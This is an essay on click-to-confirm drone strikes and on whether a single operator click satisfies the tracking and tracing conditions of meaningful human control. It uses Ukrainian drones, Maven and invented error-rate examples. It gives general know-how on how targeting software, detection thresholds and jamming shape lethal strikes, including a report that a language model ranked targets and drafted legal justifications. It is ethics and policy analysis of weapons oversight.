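# Click-to-Confirm Strikes and the Tracking and Tracing Conditions of Meaningful Human Control

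## What happens in a click-to-confirm strike

A click-to-confirm strike is an attack in which software proposes a target, a person approves it with one action (a click, a tap or a key press), and the weapon completes the attack without needing another human decision. Armed forces have moved towards these strikes for two reasons. Cameras on drones and satellites produce far more footage than analysts can watch, so software now does much of the initial screening. Radio jamming also tends to cut the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is much more useful.

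Philosophers and lawyers care about the single human action because it may be the last point at which a person decides anything. Much of the debate on autonomous weapons is about "meaningful human control", the kind of human control over a weapon that keeps people morally responsible for what it does. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires outcomes to be traceable to at least one person who can understand both what the system does and that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. Whether one click can satisfy either condition depends on what the person clicking can see, change and stop, which varies a lot between weapons.

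### From image to impact

In this invented example, a pilot and a navigator fly a small armed drone along a road behind enemy lines. Their commander, the officer who decides where, when and under which rules the crew uses the system, has told them to strike only military vehicles. Software on the drone draws a box labelled "military vehicle" around anything it classes as one. The pilot, who is the operator here, confirms the box with a button or dismisses it. In one afternoon, twenty military and eighty civilian vehicles pass under the camera.

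The crew can learn about any one vehicle only through the camera or from what the commander told them before take-off. The pilot can steer, zoom, climb, circle back for a second look or return home, but the picture may be bad. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Ukrainian crews still rely widely on analog video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution, and that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 55 to 85 metres in that time.

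The detector is the software that marks objects in the image and assigns each a class and a confidence score. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes the company's own detector. It takes in about thirty camera frames a second and needs about 30 milliseconds to output a class, a rectangle, a score and a time stamp for each object it finds. Nobody watches this happen, but developers shape the results beforehand by choosing the classes and the training pictures, and those choices matter to the crew more than they may realise. For instance, according to CSIS, the detector from the Ukrainian firm ZIR has classes for infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery.

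The software shows a box only when the detector's score reaches the confidence threshold. Say the commander in the invented case sets the threshold at 0.5. The detector then boxes 18 of the 20 military vehicles and, wrongly, 12 of the 80 civilian ones. The 12 are false alarms, and the 2 military vehicles without a box are missed targets. The operator sees 30 boxes, of which 18 are right. If the commander raises the threshold to 0.8, the detector boxes 12 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones, so 12 of the 14 boxes are right, but 8 military vehicles go unmarked. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and only a better detector reduces both. The operator has at least a chance to catch false alarms because they are boxed on the screen, but a missed target looks like any other unmarked vehicle.

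Real detectors often make both errors. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon figures that Military Times repeats from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets on his front because soldiers camouflage them. Confidence scores can also be misleading. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data. The program generates this score itself, and it can be treated as the chance of being right only if someone has checked it against outcomes in similar conditions.

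An object that passes the threshold appears on the screen inside a target box. The operator can see where the object is and what class the software gave it, and sometimes the score or an enlarged view, but not why the software chose that class. The label also doesn't indicate who is in the vehicle or what is beside it. An army ambulance labelled "military vehicle" is not a false alarm, because the label is accurate.

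The next step is the click that confirms the strike. Until then, the operator can reject the box, wait, fly closer or ask the commander, and no strike happens unless the operator clicks. The time available depends on flying speed, fuel, enemy fire and how fast the target moves. The invented crew has ten seconds before a vehicle leaves the frame.

After the click, the weapon achieves lock-on, meaning that it follows the chosen object by itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the software as storing an image of the target and holding on to it even when the target moves. This is a much narrower task than judging a target. If a child climbs onto the truck during the final approach, the software will keep following the truck, and only a person with a live picture and a working radio link can intervene. The invented drone locks on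 at 1,000 metres and flies at 25 metres a second, so its crew has 40 seconds to break off, minus any time lost to jamming and signal delay. After impact, the crew may learn the result from a second drone overhead, or not at all.

### Who finds the target

Reporters often use the same terms, such as "AI drone" and "human in the loop", for quite different weapons. Most of the confusion clears up once you ask who found the object and what happens if the operator does nothing.

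| Arrangement | Who finds the object | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Click-to-confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided marking | The operator | Puts a cursor on an object and triggers lock-on | No strike | No |
| Choice among boxes | The detector | Picks one of several target boxes | No strike | Yes |
| Single proposal | The detector | Approves or rejects one target box | No strike | Yes |
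| Veto only | The detector | Watches and may intervene | The strike goes ahead | No |

In a click-to-confirm strike, the software first identifies an object as a target, and a person then confirms or rejects it. This differs from unaided marking, in which a person picks the target out of the raw picture. The two are easy to confuse because both end with one press of a switch and a drone that flies the last stretch alone.

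The veto arrangement also falls outside the definition, because no human action approves the target. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, says her company uses both kinds of system. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, distinguishes them by whether a person takes part in the critical decision or only monitors the system and can step in. Terekh added that a person still has to take part in the final approach of her company's drones.

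Changing the settings can move a single weapon between these rows. The invented crew works mostly in the third row, and in the second when a convoy comes by and several boxes appear at once.

### Small drones in Ukraine

By late 2025 Ukrainian units were using small drones with an automatic final approach every day, though fully manual drones remained far more common. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one strike in detail. A pilot who goes by Lipa and his navigator, Bober, were looking for a Russian drone team in warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Jamming had already defeated two attempts with ordinary drones. Bober compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch. On the way down the drone, a Bumblebee, lost its link, so nobody could have called it back, and it flew on into the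 wall.

The same article describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells to drone makers. The pilot slides a square cursor over a vehicle and gets a stabilised close-up in the corner of the screen. He selects a function called pixel lock, the word "ENGAGE" appears, and he takes his hands off the controller. Several times during the test, he took back control at the last moment and steered the drone away from the car. So an operator can call off this kind of strike after the click, as long as the link works.

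In both cases the crew found the target, which puts them in the first row of the table. VGI-9 and PG Robotics' Lucky Shot belong there too. Drone makers described VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems. Its pilot enters a PIN before the mission, flies to the area, searches for a target by eye and then activates lock-on. While the link is still up, the pilot can nudge the trajectory with the right control stick, for instance towards thinner armour. PG Robotics' co-owner told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal that Lucky Shot can strike by itself only a target that the operator has already captured.

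Published figures give a rough estimate of the time available. Lucky Shot achieves lock-on from 1,000 metres, or 1,500 in good weather, and flies at up to 100 kilometres an hour with its load. At top speed, that leaves 36 to 54 seconds between lock-on and impact. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. If the link fails at the edge of that zone, an operator who locked on at 1,000 metres has 25 to 29 seconds to change their mind, and no one can intervene in the last 7 to 11 seconds.

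Jamming also shortens the time before the click. Early Underdog modules could guide a drone over only the last 400 metres. On a straight run at the same speed, a pilot had some 4 to 7 seconds between coming into lock-on range and entering the jammed zone. By summer 2025 the range had grown to 2,000 metres, which gives the pilot about a minute. But a truck fills far fewer pixels at 2,000 metres than at 400, so a pilot who locks on early decides from a worse picture.

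There is less evidence about which Ukrainian drones propose targets themselves. ZIR's module detects targets automatically, and CSIS says it locks on to them from a kilometre away, but doesn't say whether the pilot approves each one. If the pilot does, ZIR's system is click-to-confirm. Otherwise, the pilot has a veto at most. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (2025) cites an expert who says builders can already put a target-recognition chip and an autonomous-flight chip on the same drone, but Ukrainian forces don't let the two run alone because false alarms are still too frequent. A drone with both chips is a click-to-confirm weapon if a person must approve the target before the drone flies itself to it. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to an operator. However, these companies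 were describing their own products, and The New York Times found that some weapons in Ukraine could already identify targets at the end of a flight without human involvement.

A video clip that begins with a coloured square around the target does not show whether the software or the pilot found the target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes videos in which a drone called Hornet spots a Russian truck and marks it with a red square before diving. The software may have found the truck, but a square can also appear after a pilot has chosen the target. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot picked out the truck in a zoomed picture and flipped a switch, and the red square then appeared to show that the onboard program had taken over.

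This distinction may not hold for long. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports in *The Fourth Law* that The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, one of the largest Ukrainian makers of small attack drones, announced mass production of drones with automatic final approach in September 2025. The Fourth Law's published plan later adds automatic targeting, in which a neural network picks out the objects, and the company was already testing this when it spoke to CSIS. After such an upgrade, the pilot responds to a proposed target instead of marking one, and may well do so with the same hand movement.

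### Approving targets at a command post

With Maven Smart System, the person who clicks to confirm works in an office, far from the weapon. The US data company Palantir builds the system for the Pentagon, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of how people use it. The system gathers feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources (179 of them at the US command for the Middle East in 2024) onto one map. Computer-vision programs search the images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes.

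Here the software does make proposals. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effect on the same screen. Users can also check and correct the software's labels, and a recommendation program ranks the weapons. The proposals went further during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

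The process takes several clicks and fits the definition less closely than it appears to. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes software that helps people decide from weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and describes targeting as involving many stages and many people. Maven is decision-support software. The yellow box and the approving user look the same whether the order goes to a crewed aircraft or a missile. An aircraft's crew still has decisions to make, so that strike is not click-to-confirm from end to end. If the order goes to a missile that flies to stored coordinates, it is the last decision anyone needs to make.

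CSIS doesn't say how long a single approval takes or whether a user can recall a strike after ordering it. Recall presumably depends on the weapon, since an officer can radio a pilot to call off a strike but can't recall a fired shell. Only the overall pace of strikes is public. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds across all the forces taking part. A person may have spent much longer than that on each target, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared a good part of the list in advance. Staffing figures also suggest a faster pace, however. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Software took over much of the collecting and sorting, and each remaining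 person handled far more targets.

### A strike with no click

In January 2026 a drone flew over a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The flight was part of ALMA, a programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors for cheap drones that search an area before they strike, and Scaleout supplied the software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the mission's limits and pushed a button to start it. They also kept a pilot on standby with a continuous connection, but the pilot did not intervene.

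The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which leaves under two minutes for everything after the search. The drone didn't need an answer from anyone during that time. The button press at the start approved a mission to look for a type of vehicle, before the drone had found any.

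Scaleout has published a step-by-step account of a very similar flight, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. The first steps are the same as in the invented crew's drone. A detector processes the image and gives each detection a class, a box and a score. The software then computes a weighted score for every detection and passes the highest-scoring one to the navigation program, whereas the crew would see a box and press a button. If the target disappears, the software keeps its last known position in memory, and it starts the final approach once it finds the target again above a confidence threshold. If something that scores higher comes into view on the way, the drone can switch to it without human confirmation.

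The standby pilot makes the ALMA flight a borderline case for the veto row, at least on paper. Without a pilot or a link, it wouldn't fit any row of the table. Smith describes that case in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, where a person approves an area and the machine treats whatever it recognises inside as open to attack. For the invented crew, the equivalent would be a commander who draws a line around the road and sends the drone out with nobody at the screen. With the threshold at 0.5, all 30 boxes from that afternoon would become targets, including 12 civilian vehicles.

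## The account of control behind the two conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 used it in a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. It caught on before anyone had settled what it meant, and Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a clear definition it might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a theory of it. They took most of that theory from the philosophy of free will, which had long debated what kind of control makes someone responsible for an action.

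### A person, a light and a button

A common proposal is to keep a person "in the loop", so that an attack can't go ahead until a human acts. Horowitz and Scharre, drawing on the philosopher Peter Asaro, imagine a person in a room who, every time a light bulb goes on, has to press a button that fires a weapon. This person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets and makes no decisions about them.

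Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot can't see the target either, gets all information about it from sensors and computers, and fires a missile that a computer guides. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful. The person with the light bulb makes no such judgement. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from a similar claim, that pressing "fire" when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't human control in any substantive sense.

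Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the button example to explain why a person's presence in the loop isn't enough for control. The person may lack the information or options to influence what happens, or may influence one part of the process but not another that matters more morally. The invented crew from the previous section could have both problems. The operator decides whether the drone dives, but the developers chose the detector's classes and training pictures, and the commander set the threshold. If the operator confirms every box, the drone strikes all 30 boxed vehicles, 12 of them civilian, just as it would if no confirmation were required. Each click causes a strike, in that the strike wouldn't happen without it, but the clicks don't affect which of the boxed vehicles the drone hits.

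A larger causal role doesn't guarantee meaningful human control either. Someone can intend and cause a strike while unfit to respond properly to the situation, or while badly misjudging what the system can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government names the operator as responsible without ensuring that these requirements are met, the blame may be unfair and a court may refuse to uphold it. The result could be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions of moral responsibility.

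### Guidance control

Incompatibilists hold that people are responsible only if they have a special power to make decisions free from the influence of genes, upbringing and circumstance. Some of them think humans have this power, and others conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible without it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't take a side in the general debate, but they build on compatibilism because compatibilists judge responsibility by how an action comes about, and so can ask whether a process that includes a machine still has the right features. If responsibility came from a power that only humans have, one might think that handing any decision to a machine destroys responsibility.

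The theory they adapt comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process leading to the decision, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if it can recognise strong reasons to act or not to act and produce the matching behaviour. It has to do this in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, though not in all of them. Fischer and Ravizza call such a mechanism "moderately" responsive. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and be unable to do it. Potent drugs, brain lesions and addiction can similarly break the connection between recognising a reason and acting on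 it, which is why people accept them as excuses.

Checking for responsiveness means asking what the actual mechanism would do in situations that didn't occur. Fischer and Ravizza don't require that the agent could have brought those situations about. Similarly, a fuse is sound if it would blow under an overload, even if no overload ever comes. So correctly confirming a box around a tank isn't enough to show that an operator is responsive. That also depends on whether the same operator, working the same way, would have dismissed the box had it been around a school bus.

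The second requirement, ownership, concerns the agent's relation to the mechanism. The agent must understand that their decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to the agent because of those effects, and must base both beliefs on suitable evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. This person chose the method knowing it was random, so they can't blame the coin afterwards. Ownership is missing when brainwashing, subliminal persuasion or other manipulation produced the mechanism, even if the manipulated person responds to reasons perfectly well, because the reasons are someone else's.

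### From one mind to a crew and its equipment

Fischer and Ravizza mostly had in mind a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on work in cognitive science and philosophy that treats the mind as extending into tools and surroundings, and propose that a weapon system can be part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. If so, one can ask whether the whole arrangement of operators, software and interface responds to reasons.

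A sceptic could object that a detector isn't part of anyone's mind. I don't think much hangs on this.

A strike results from a process that includes the detector, whatever one believes about minds, so we can ask how that process would have gone if the reasons had been different. Ownership is harder to transfer. People can take responsibility for their own habits of decision because they live with them, but a drone pilot didn't make the neural network and can't inspect it. In the 2018 version, the owner therefore no longer has to be the person who acts, and can be someone else in the chain of design and use.

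Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to say more exactly what responding to the world involves. They also take the word "tracking" from it, and note that their usage differs from the military one. Nozick was dealing with cases in which someone has a true and justified belief but doesn't seem to know. In their example, a viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is champion. In fact rain had stopped play, the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players, and Federer went on to win the real match later. The viewer had good grounds for the belief, but it is true by luck.

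Nozick responded by adding two conditions to true belief: the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. The viewer fails the first condition, because they would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost.

The same pair of conditionals can be applied to a method that a soldier uses to find out whether children are present at a target:

- If there were no children at the target, the method would not indicate that there were.
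- If there were children at the target, the method would indicate it.

Both are claims about what would happen, so a run of correct results doesn't establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier that learned to separate photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave the right answers by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

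Nozick's conditionals don't require perfection. A machine-learning tool gives probable answers rather than certain ones, but it can still qualify if it responds to the relevant facts reliably enough for the purpose. In the invented case, the detector boxes 90% of military vehicles (18 of 20) and 15% of civilian ones (12 of 80). The conditionals identify these as the two rates to check, but they don't set a threshold for either.

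A weapon system has to respond to more than facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for a "dual" relation, in which the system also follows the moral reasons of the people using it and puts them into effect. If the apparent children at a target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the reasons for and against attacking change, and the system's behaviour should be able to change with them. It should also be able to change when the commander has reason to want something different. If the commander of the invented crew learned that a convoy was on its way to surrender, the detector would go on drawing boxes around the trucks, so the order not to strike would have to take effect through the crew.

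### The wording of the conditions

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" if it is to be under meaningful human control. This applies no matter how many layers of software and equipment lie between a human being and the final effects. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" add a separate requirement, so a weapon that would respond correctly doesn't meet the condition as written if nobody has tested it in a way that shows this.

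The tracing condition says that the system's actions should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of using it.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may have "legitimate moral reactions" to them, such as blame, given their role and what the system does.

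The same person has to meet both. It isn't enough for an engineer to know the weapon's limits while an officer accepts the blame. The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easier to meet, since a person who could have found out but didn't bother may still meet it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a system may be outside meaningful human control if commanders don't perceive its actions as their own, which seems to require actual understanding. They don't resolve this conflict.

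The idea of tracing comes from discussions of cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk at the moment of the crash to meet the conditions for responsibility, but their responsibility traces back to their earlier choice to drink, knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. The 2018 paper extends this to cases with several people and intelligent machines, so the relevant understanding can come before the strike and belong to someone other than the person who launched it.

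### What counts as the system, and whose reasons count

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never formally claim that the two together are sufficient, though they mostly write as if this were so. They are explicit that control doesn't guarantee good conduct. In a footnote, they say the account offers no safeguard against evil controllers, and they accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack may be in control of it. So even if a click met both conditions, and someone was therefore responsible for the strike, the strike could still be wrong.

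The system under assessment includes its human operators and the interface they use, so a careful operator can make up for a poor detector. Suppose the operator in the invented crew looks carefully at the 30 boxes, confirms 17 of the 18 correct ones and dismisses 10 of the 12 false alarms. The crew and drone together then strike 85% of the military vehicles and 2.5% of the civilian ones, although the detector itself is no better. An operator who is tired or rushed, or whose screen shows too little, can also make the whole system less responsive than its software.

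Whether a system tracks something also depends on what the people using it know. Another footnote describes a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is in the tank. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, because they can work out the true level, but not for a new crew that hasn't heard about it. Similarly, an operator who knows that 12 of every 30 boxes tend to be wrong is in a better position than one who has heard only that the software finds military vehicles, even if they see the same screen.

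The system must respond to human reasons, but not necessarily the operator's. It can be under meaningful human control while failing to follow its operator's reasons in some situations, provided it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as designers, commanders or legislators. These reasons may be proximal (close to the act) or distal (further from it). Which of them count has to be judged case by case, from the weapon, the chain of command and the circumstances, and this makes the condition partly a moral one. Two people who accept the condition can agree about everything a weapon does and still disagree about whether it meets the condition, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

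How much responsiveness is enough also depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a robot working in healthcare should respond more to a person's signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They add that one can sometimes change the setting instead of the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road where separate lanes keep cyclists out of its way. A commander could do something similar by closing the road to civilian traffic. The detector would be no better at telling a van from an army truck, but it would no longer encounter civilian vans.

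This flexibility bears on an objection in Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about drone swarms in disaster relief. Longo argues that the dominant accounts of responsibility, including the 2018 one, assume a person who can always intervene knowingly and with full awareness of the situation. He would require only that people can generally recognise relevant reasons, respond to them within their role and answer for what they did. The objection fits some proposals well. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, said that a commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". The objection fits the 2018 account less well, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness and allow the understanding to be held by someone other than the operator.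 Longo's own criteria are fairly close to theirs but demand less of the individual.

### Must someone decide close in time to each attack?

If the relevant reasons and understanding can belong to people far from the strike, it isn't obvious that anyone has to approve each target. Asaro and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, however, hold that meaningful human control always requires a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. According to Horowitz and Scharre, Asaro thinks the law of war already implies a human judgement in every decision to use lethal force, and he derives this from rights to human dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents.

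Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues the opposite. Before a NATO strike, people set goals, choose and check targets, compare weapons, assign one and plan the mission in detail. These steps lead to what he calls the central decision, which is to pass the point where humans can no longer influence the direct violent effects. Usually that point is the pull of a trigger. With a cruise missile that people can reprogram in flight, it comes later, at the last moment when reprogramming is possible. With a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires by itself, it comes earlier, at launch.

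By this standard, the click in a click-to-confirm strike may not be the central decision. If jamming cuts the hypothetical drone's link 250 metres from the target, the crew can still call off the attack for the first 30 of the 40 seconds between click and impact, so the point of no return comes 30 seconds after the click. If the link drops at lock-on, the click is the point of no return. If the commander sends the drone out with nobody at the screen, the central decision is the launch.

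Whoever takes the central decision must be convinced that the expected effects will be lawful and in line with orders. Roorda lists what this person needs to know about:

- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon will probably work and what effects it will have;
- how the situation might change before the effects occur;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- the legal and operational requirements.

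If the person isn't convinced, they should postpone or cancel the attack, or plan further until the uncertainty is small enough. They can shrink the area, shorten the time between decision and effect, seal off the surroundings, or choose types of target that don't resemble anything civilian nearby. He points out that the law of war applies to the result and doesn't require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. He also expects commanders may restrict sophisticated weapons more tightly than simple ones, because they are less sure how a complex weapon will react.

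Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the effect in space or time, and that rules and institutions help determine who is in control. But they think he assumes too readily that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A procedure can require a commander to assess a complicated weapon without making the commander able to do so. If nobody is able to, the tracing condition fails even though everyone followed the rules. They also side with the critics about the weapons of their day, which could not reliably make the distinctions the law requires. If such a weapon started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, it would not be under meaningful human control. They allow that a future weapon might be, given better technology, better training and the right kind of mission.

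Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also criticize both sides in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* They consider control at the planning stage alone too permissive, especially when the weapon may attack targets that turn up during the mission or when civilians are nearby, and a single strict rule for every weapon too restrictive.

The disagreement with Asaro concerns more than the reliability of current weapons. If a near-time decision matters because it makes mistakes less likely, another safeguard could in principle do the same, and the dispute with Roorda is an empirical one about which safeguards work. If it matters because people are owed a human judgement before someone kills them, no improvement in the detector can replace it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't really answer this second argument, because their account concerns what keeps people responsible,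 and somebody can be fully responsible for an attack in which nobody considered the individual victims.

Even so, Asaro's position gives little support to the bare click. He wants a judgement about each attack, and a person who presses a button when a light goes on, an example that goes back to his work, makes no such judgement. By contrast, an early writer on meaningful human control denies, in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the concept ever meant a human must push a button for every engagement.

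Under the 2018 account, a click is neither required nor enough. Suppose the commander closes the road at both ends, makes sure no civilian vehicles remain on it, and sends the drone out with nobody at the screen. The attack could still meet both conditions if the commander understands the detector, accepts responsibility for the result and has good grounds to think that nothing protected, such as an army ambulance, will drive past. The next day the road is open again. An operator confirms all 30 boxes as they appear, and the drone still hits 12 civilian vehicles.

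## Tracking the facts on the ground

The tracking condition covers facts as well as reasons. An operator may want to spare civilians and still kill them if nothing on the screen distinguishes a bread van from an army truck. For a click-to-confirm strike, the factual part of the condition therefore depends on whether the drone would still have hit each object if that object had been civilian.

Whether the system tracks the facts on the ground depends on the detector and the operator together, because the drone hits a civilian object only if the detector wrongly boxes it and the operator confirms the box. A detector that almost never boxes civilian objects can therefore make up for an operator who confirms everything, and a careful operator can make up for a poor detector.

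### One detector, three operators

Suppose the invented crew gets a better detector and keeps flying for several weeks, during which 1,000 objects pass under the camera, 200 military and 800 civilian. The detector boxes 180 of the military objects (90%) and 40 of the civilian ones (5%), so 40 of its 220 boxes are wrong.

Three hypothetical operators each work through the same 220 boxes. The approver confirms them all, so the drone makes 220 strikes, of which 40 (18.2%) hit civilian objects. The random rejecter has heard that good operators don't approve everything, and dismisses one box in ten without looking inside it. On average this removes 18 right boxes and 4 wrong ones, leaving 198 strikes, of which 36 (still 18.2%) hit civilian objects. The careful operator examines each box and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, along with 10% of the right ones by mistake. That leaves 170 strikes, of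 which 8 (4.7%) hit civilian objects.

| Operator | Right boxes confirmed | Wrong boxes confirmed | Strikes | Civilian share of strikes | Operator discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | 180 of 180 | 40 of 40 | 220 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Random rejecter | 162 of 180 | 36 of 40 | 198 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Careful operator | 162 of 180 | 8 of 40 | 170 | 4.7% | 0.7 |

Operator discrimination is the share of right boxes an operator confirms minus the share of wrong boxes they confirm. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for the approver, 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the random rejecter, and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the careful operator. An operator who never made a mistake would score 1. Scores can also fall below zero. For example, an operator who dismisses every blurred box may reject mostly camouflaged army trucks and keep the bread vans, which are not camouflaged.

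Rejecting boxes at random doesn't lower the civilian share of strikes. If an operator confirms the same fraction *c* of right and wrong boxes, that share is 40*c* / (180*c* + 40*c*), which equals 40/220 for any nonzero *c*. This is rubber-stamping, which means confirming proposals at a rate that doesn't depend on whether they are right. The random rejecter spares four civilian objects but also lets 18 military ones go, the same result the commander could get by flying a tenth less.

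A rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show how well an operator distinguishes military targets from civilian objects. The careful operator rejects 50 of the 220 boxes, or 23%. Someone who rejected 50 boxes at random would have the same rejection rate and also approve 170 strikes, but about 31 of those would hit civilian objects instead of 8. An army that cites rejections as proof that its operators think for themselves hasn't yet shown that they reject the right boxes.

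A high approval rate is just as inconclusive. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven software. In the book, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the detector is right 99 times in 100, even a perfect operator will accept almost everything. If it is right six times in ten, three proposals in a row will all be right only about one time in five, so a habit of accepting them all is alarming.

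A commander needs to know the rates at which an operator confirms right and wrong boxes, because different pairs of rates can produce the same operator discrimination score. An operator who confirms 70% of the right boxes and none of the wrong ones scores 0.7 and hits 126 military objects and no civilian ones. One who confirms every right box and 30% of the wrong ones also scores 0.7, but hits 180 military objects and 12 civilian ones.

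Measuring them is hard in war because someone has to know which boxes were wrong. A crew may learn what it hit, but nobody inspects the objects it dismissed. The practical method is to mix in boxes whose contents the examiner already knows, on training flights or in a simulator. The 0.7 above is invented, and only experiments can show how close real people come to it.

The two error rates also describe the whole system. With the approver, the drone strikes 90% of military objects and 5% of civilian ones, and the difference between those rates comes entirely from the detector. With the careful operator, it strikes 81% of military objects and 1% of civilian ones. A system can therefore track the facts even when the click adds no information. If the detector were reliable enough for the purpose, the system would track them equally well with the approver or with no operator, because the approver's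 click would contribute nothing.

### Right for the wrong reason

A 1% strike rate on civilian objects is evidence about what would have happened if a military truck that the drone hit had been civilian, but it doesn't answer that question directly. The rate describes civilian objects that actually passed under the camera, whereas the question is about a truck that was in fact military.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, which shows that a system can score well while relying on the wrong feature. More test pictures from the same source would only have confirmed its good score, since they would have had the same link between wolves and snow. Exposing the fault required a picture of a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require the right answer across "a great variety of possible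 worlds", including snow and green vegetation. They also repeat a story, which they present as alleged, about a program that learned to separate enemy from friendly tanks by whether the sky was cloudy.

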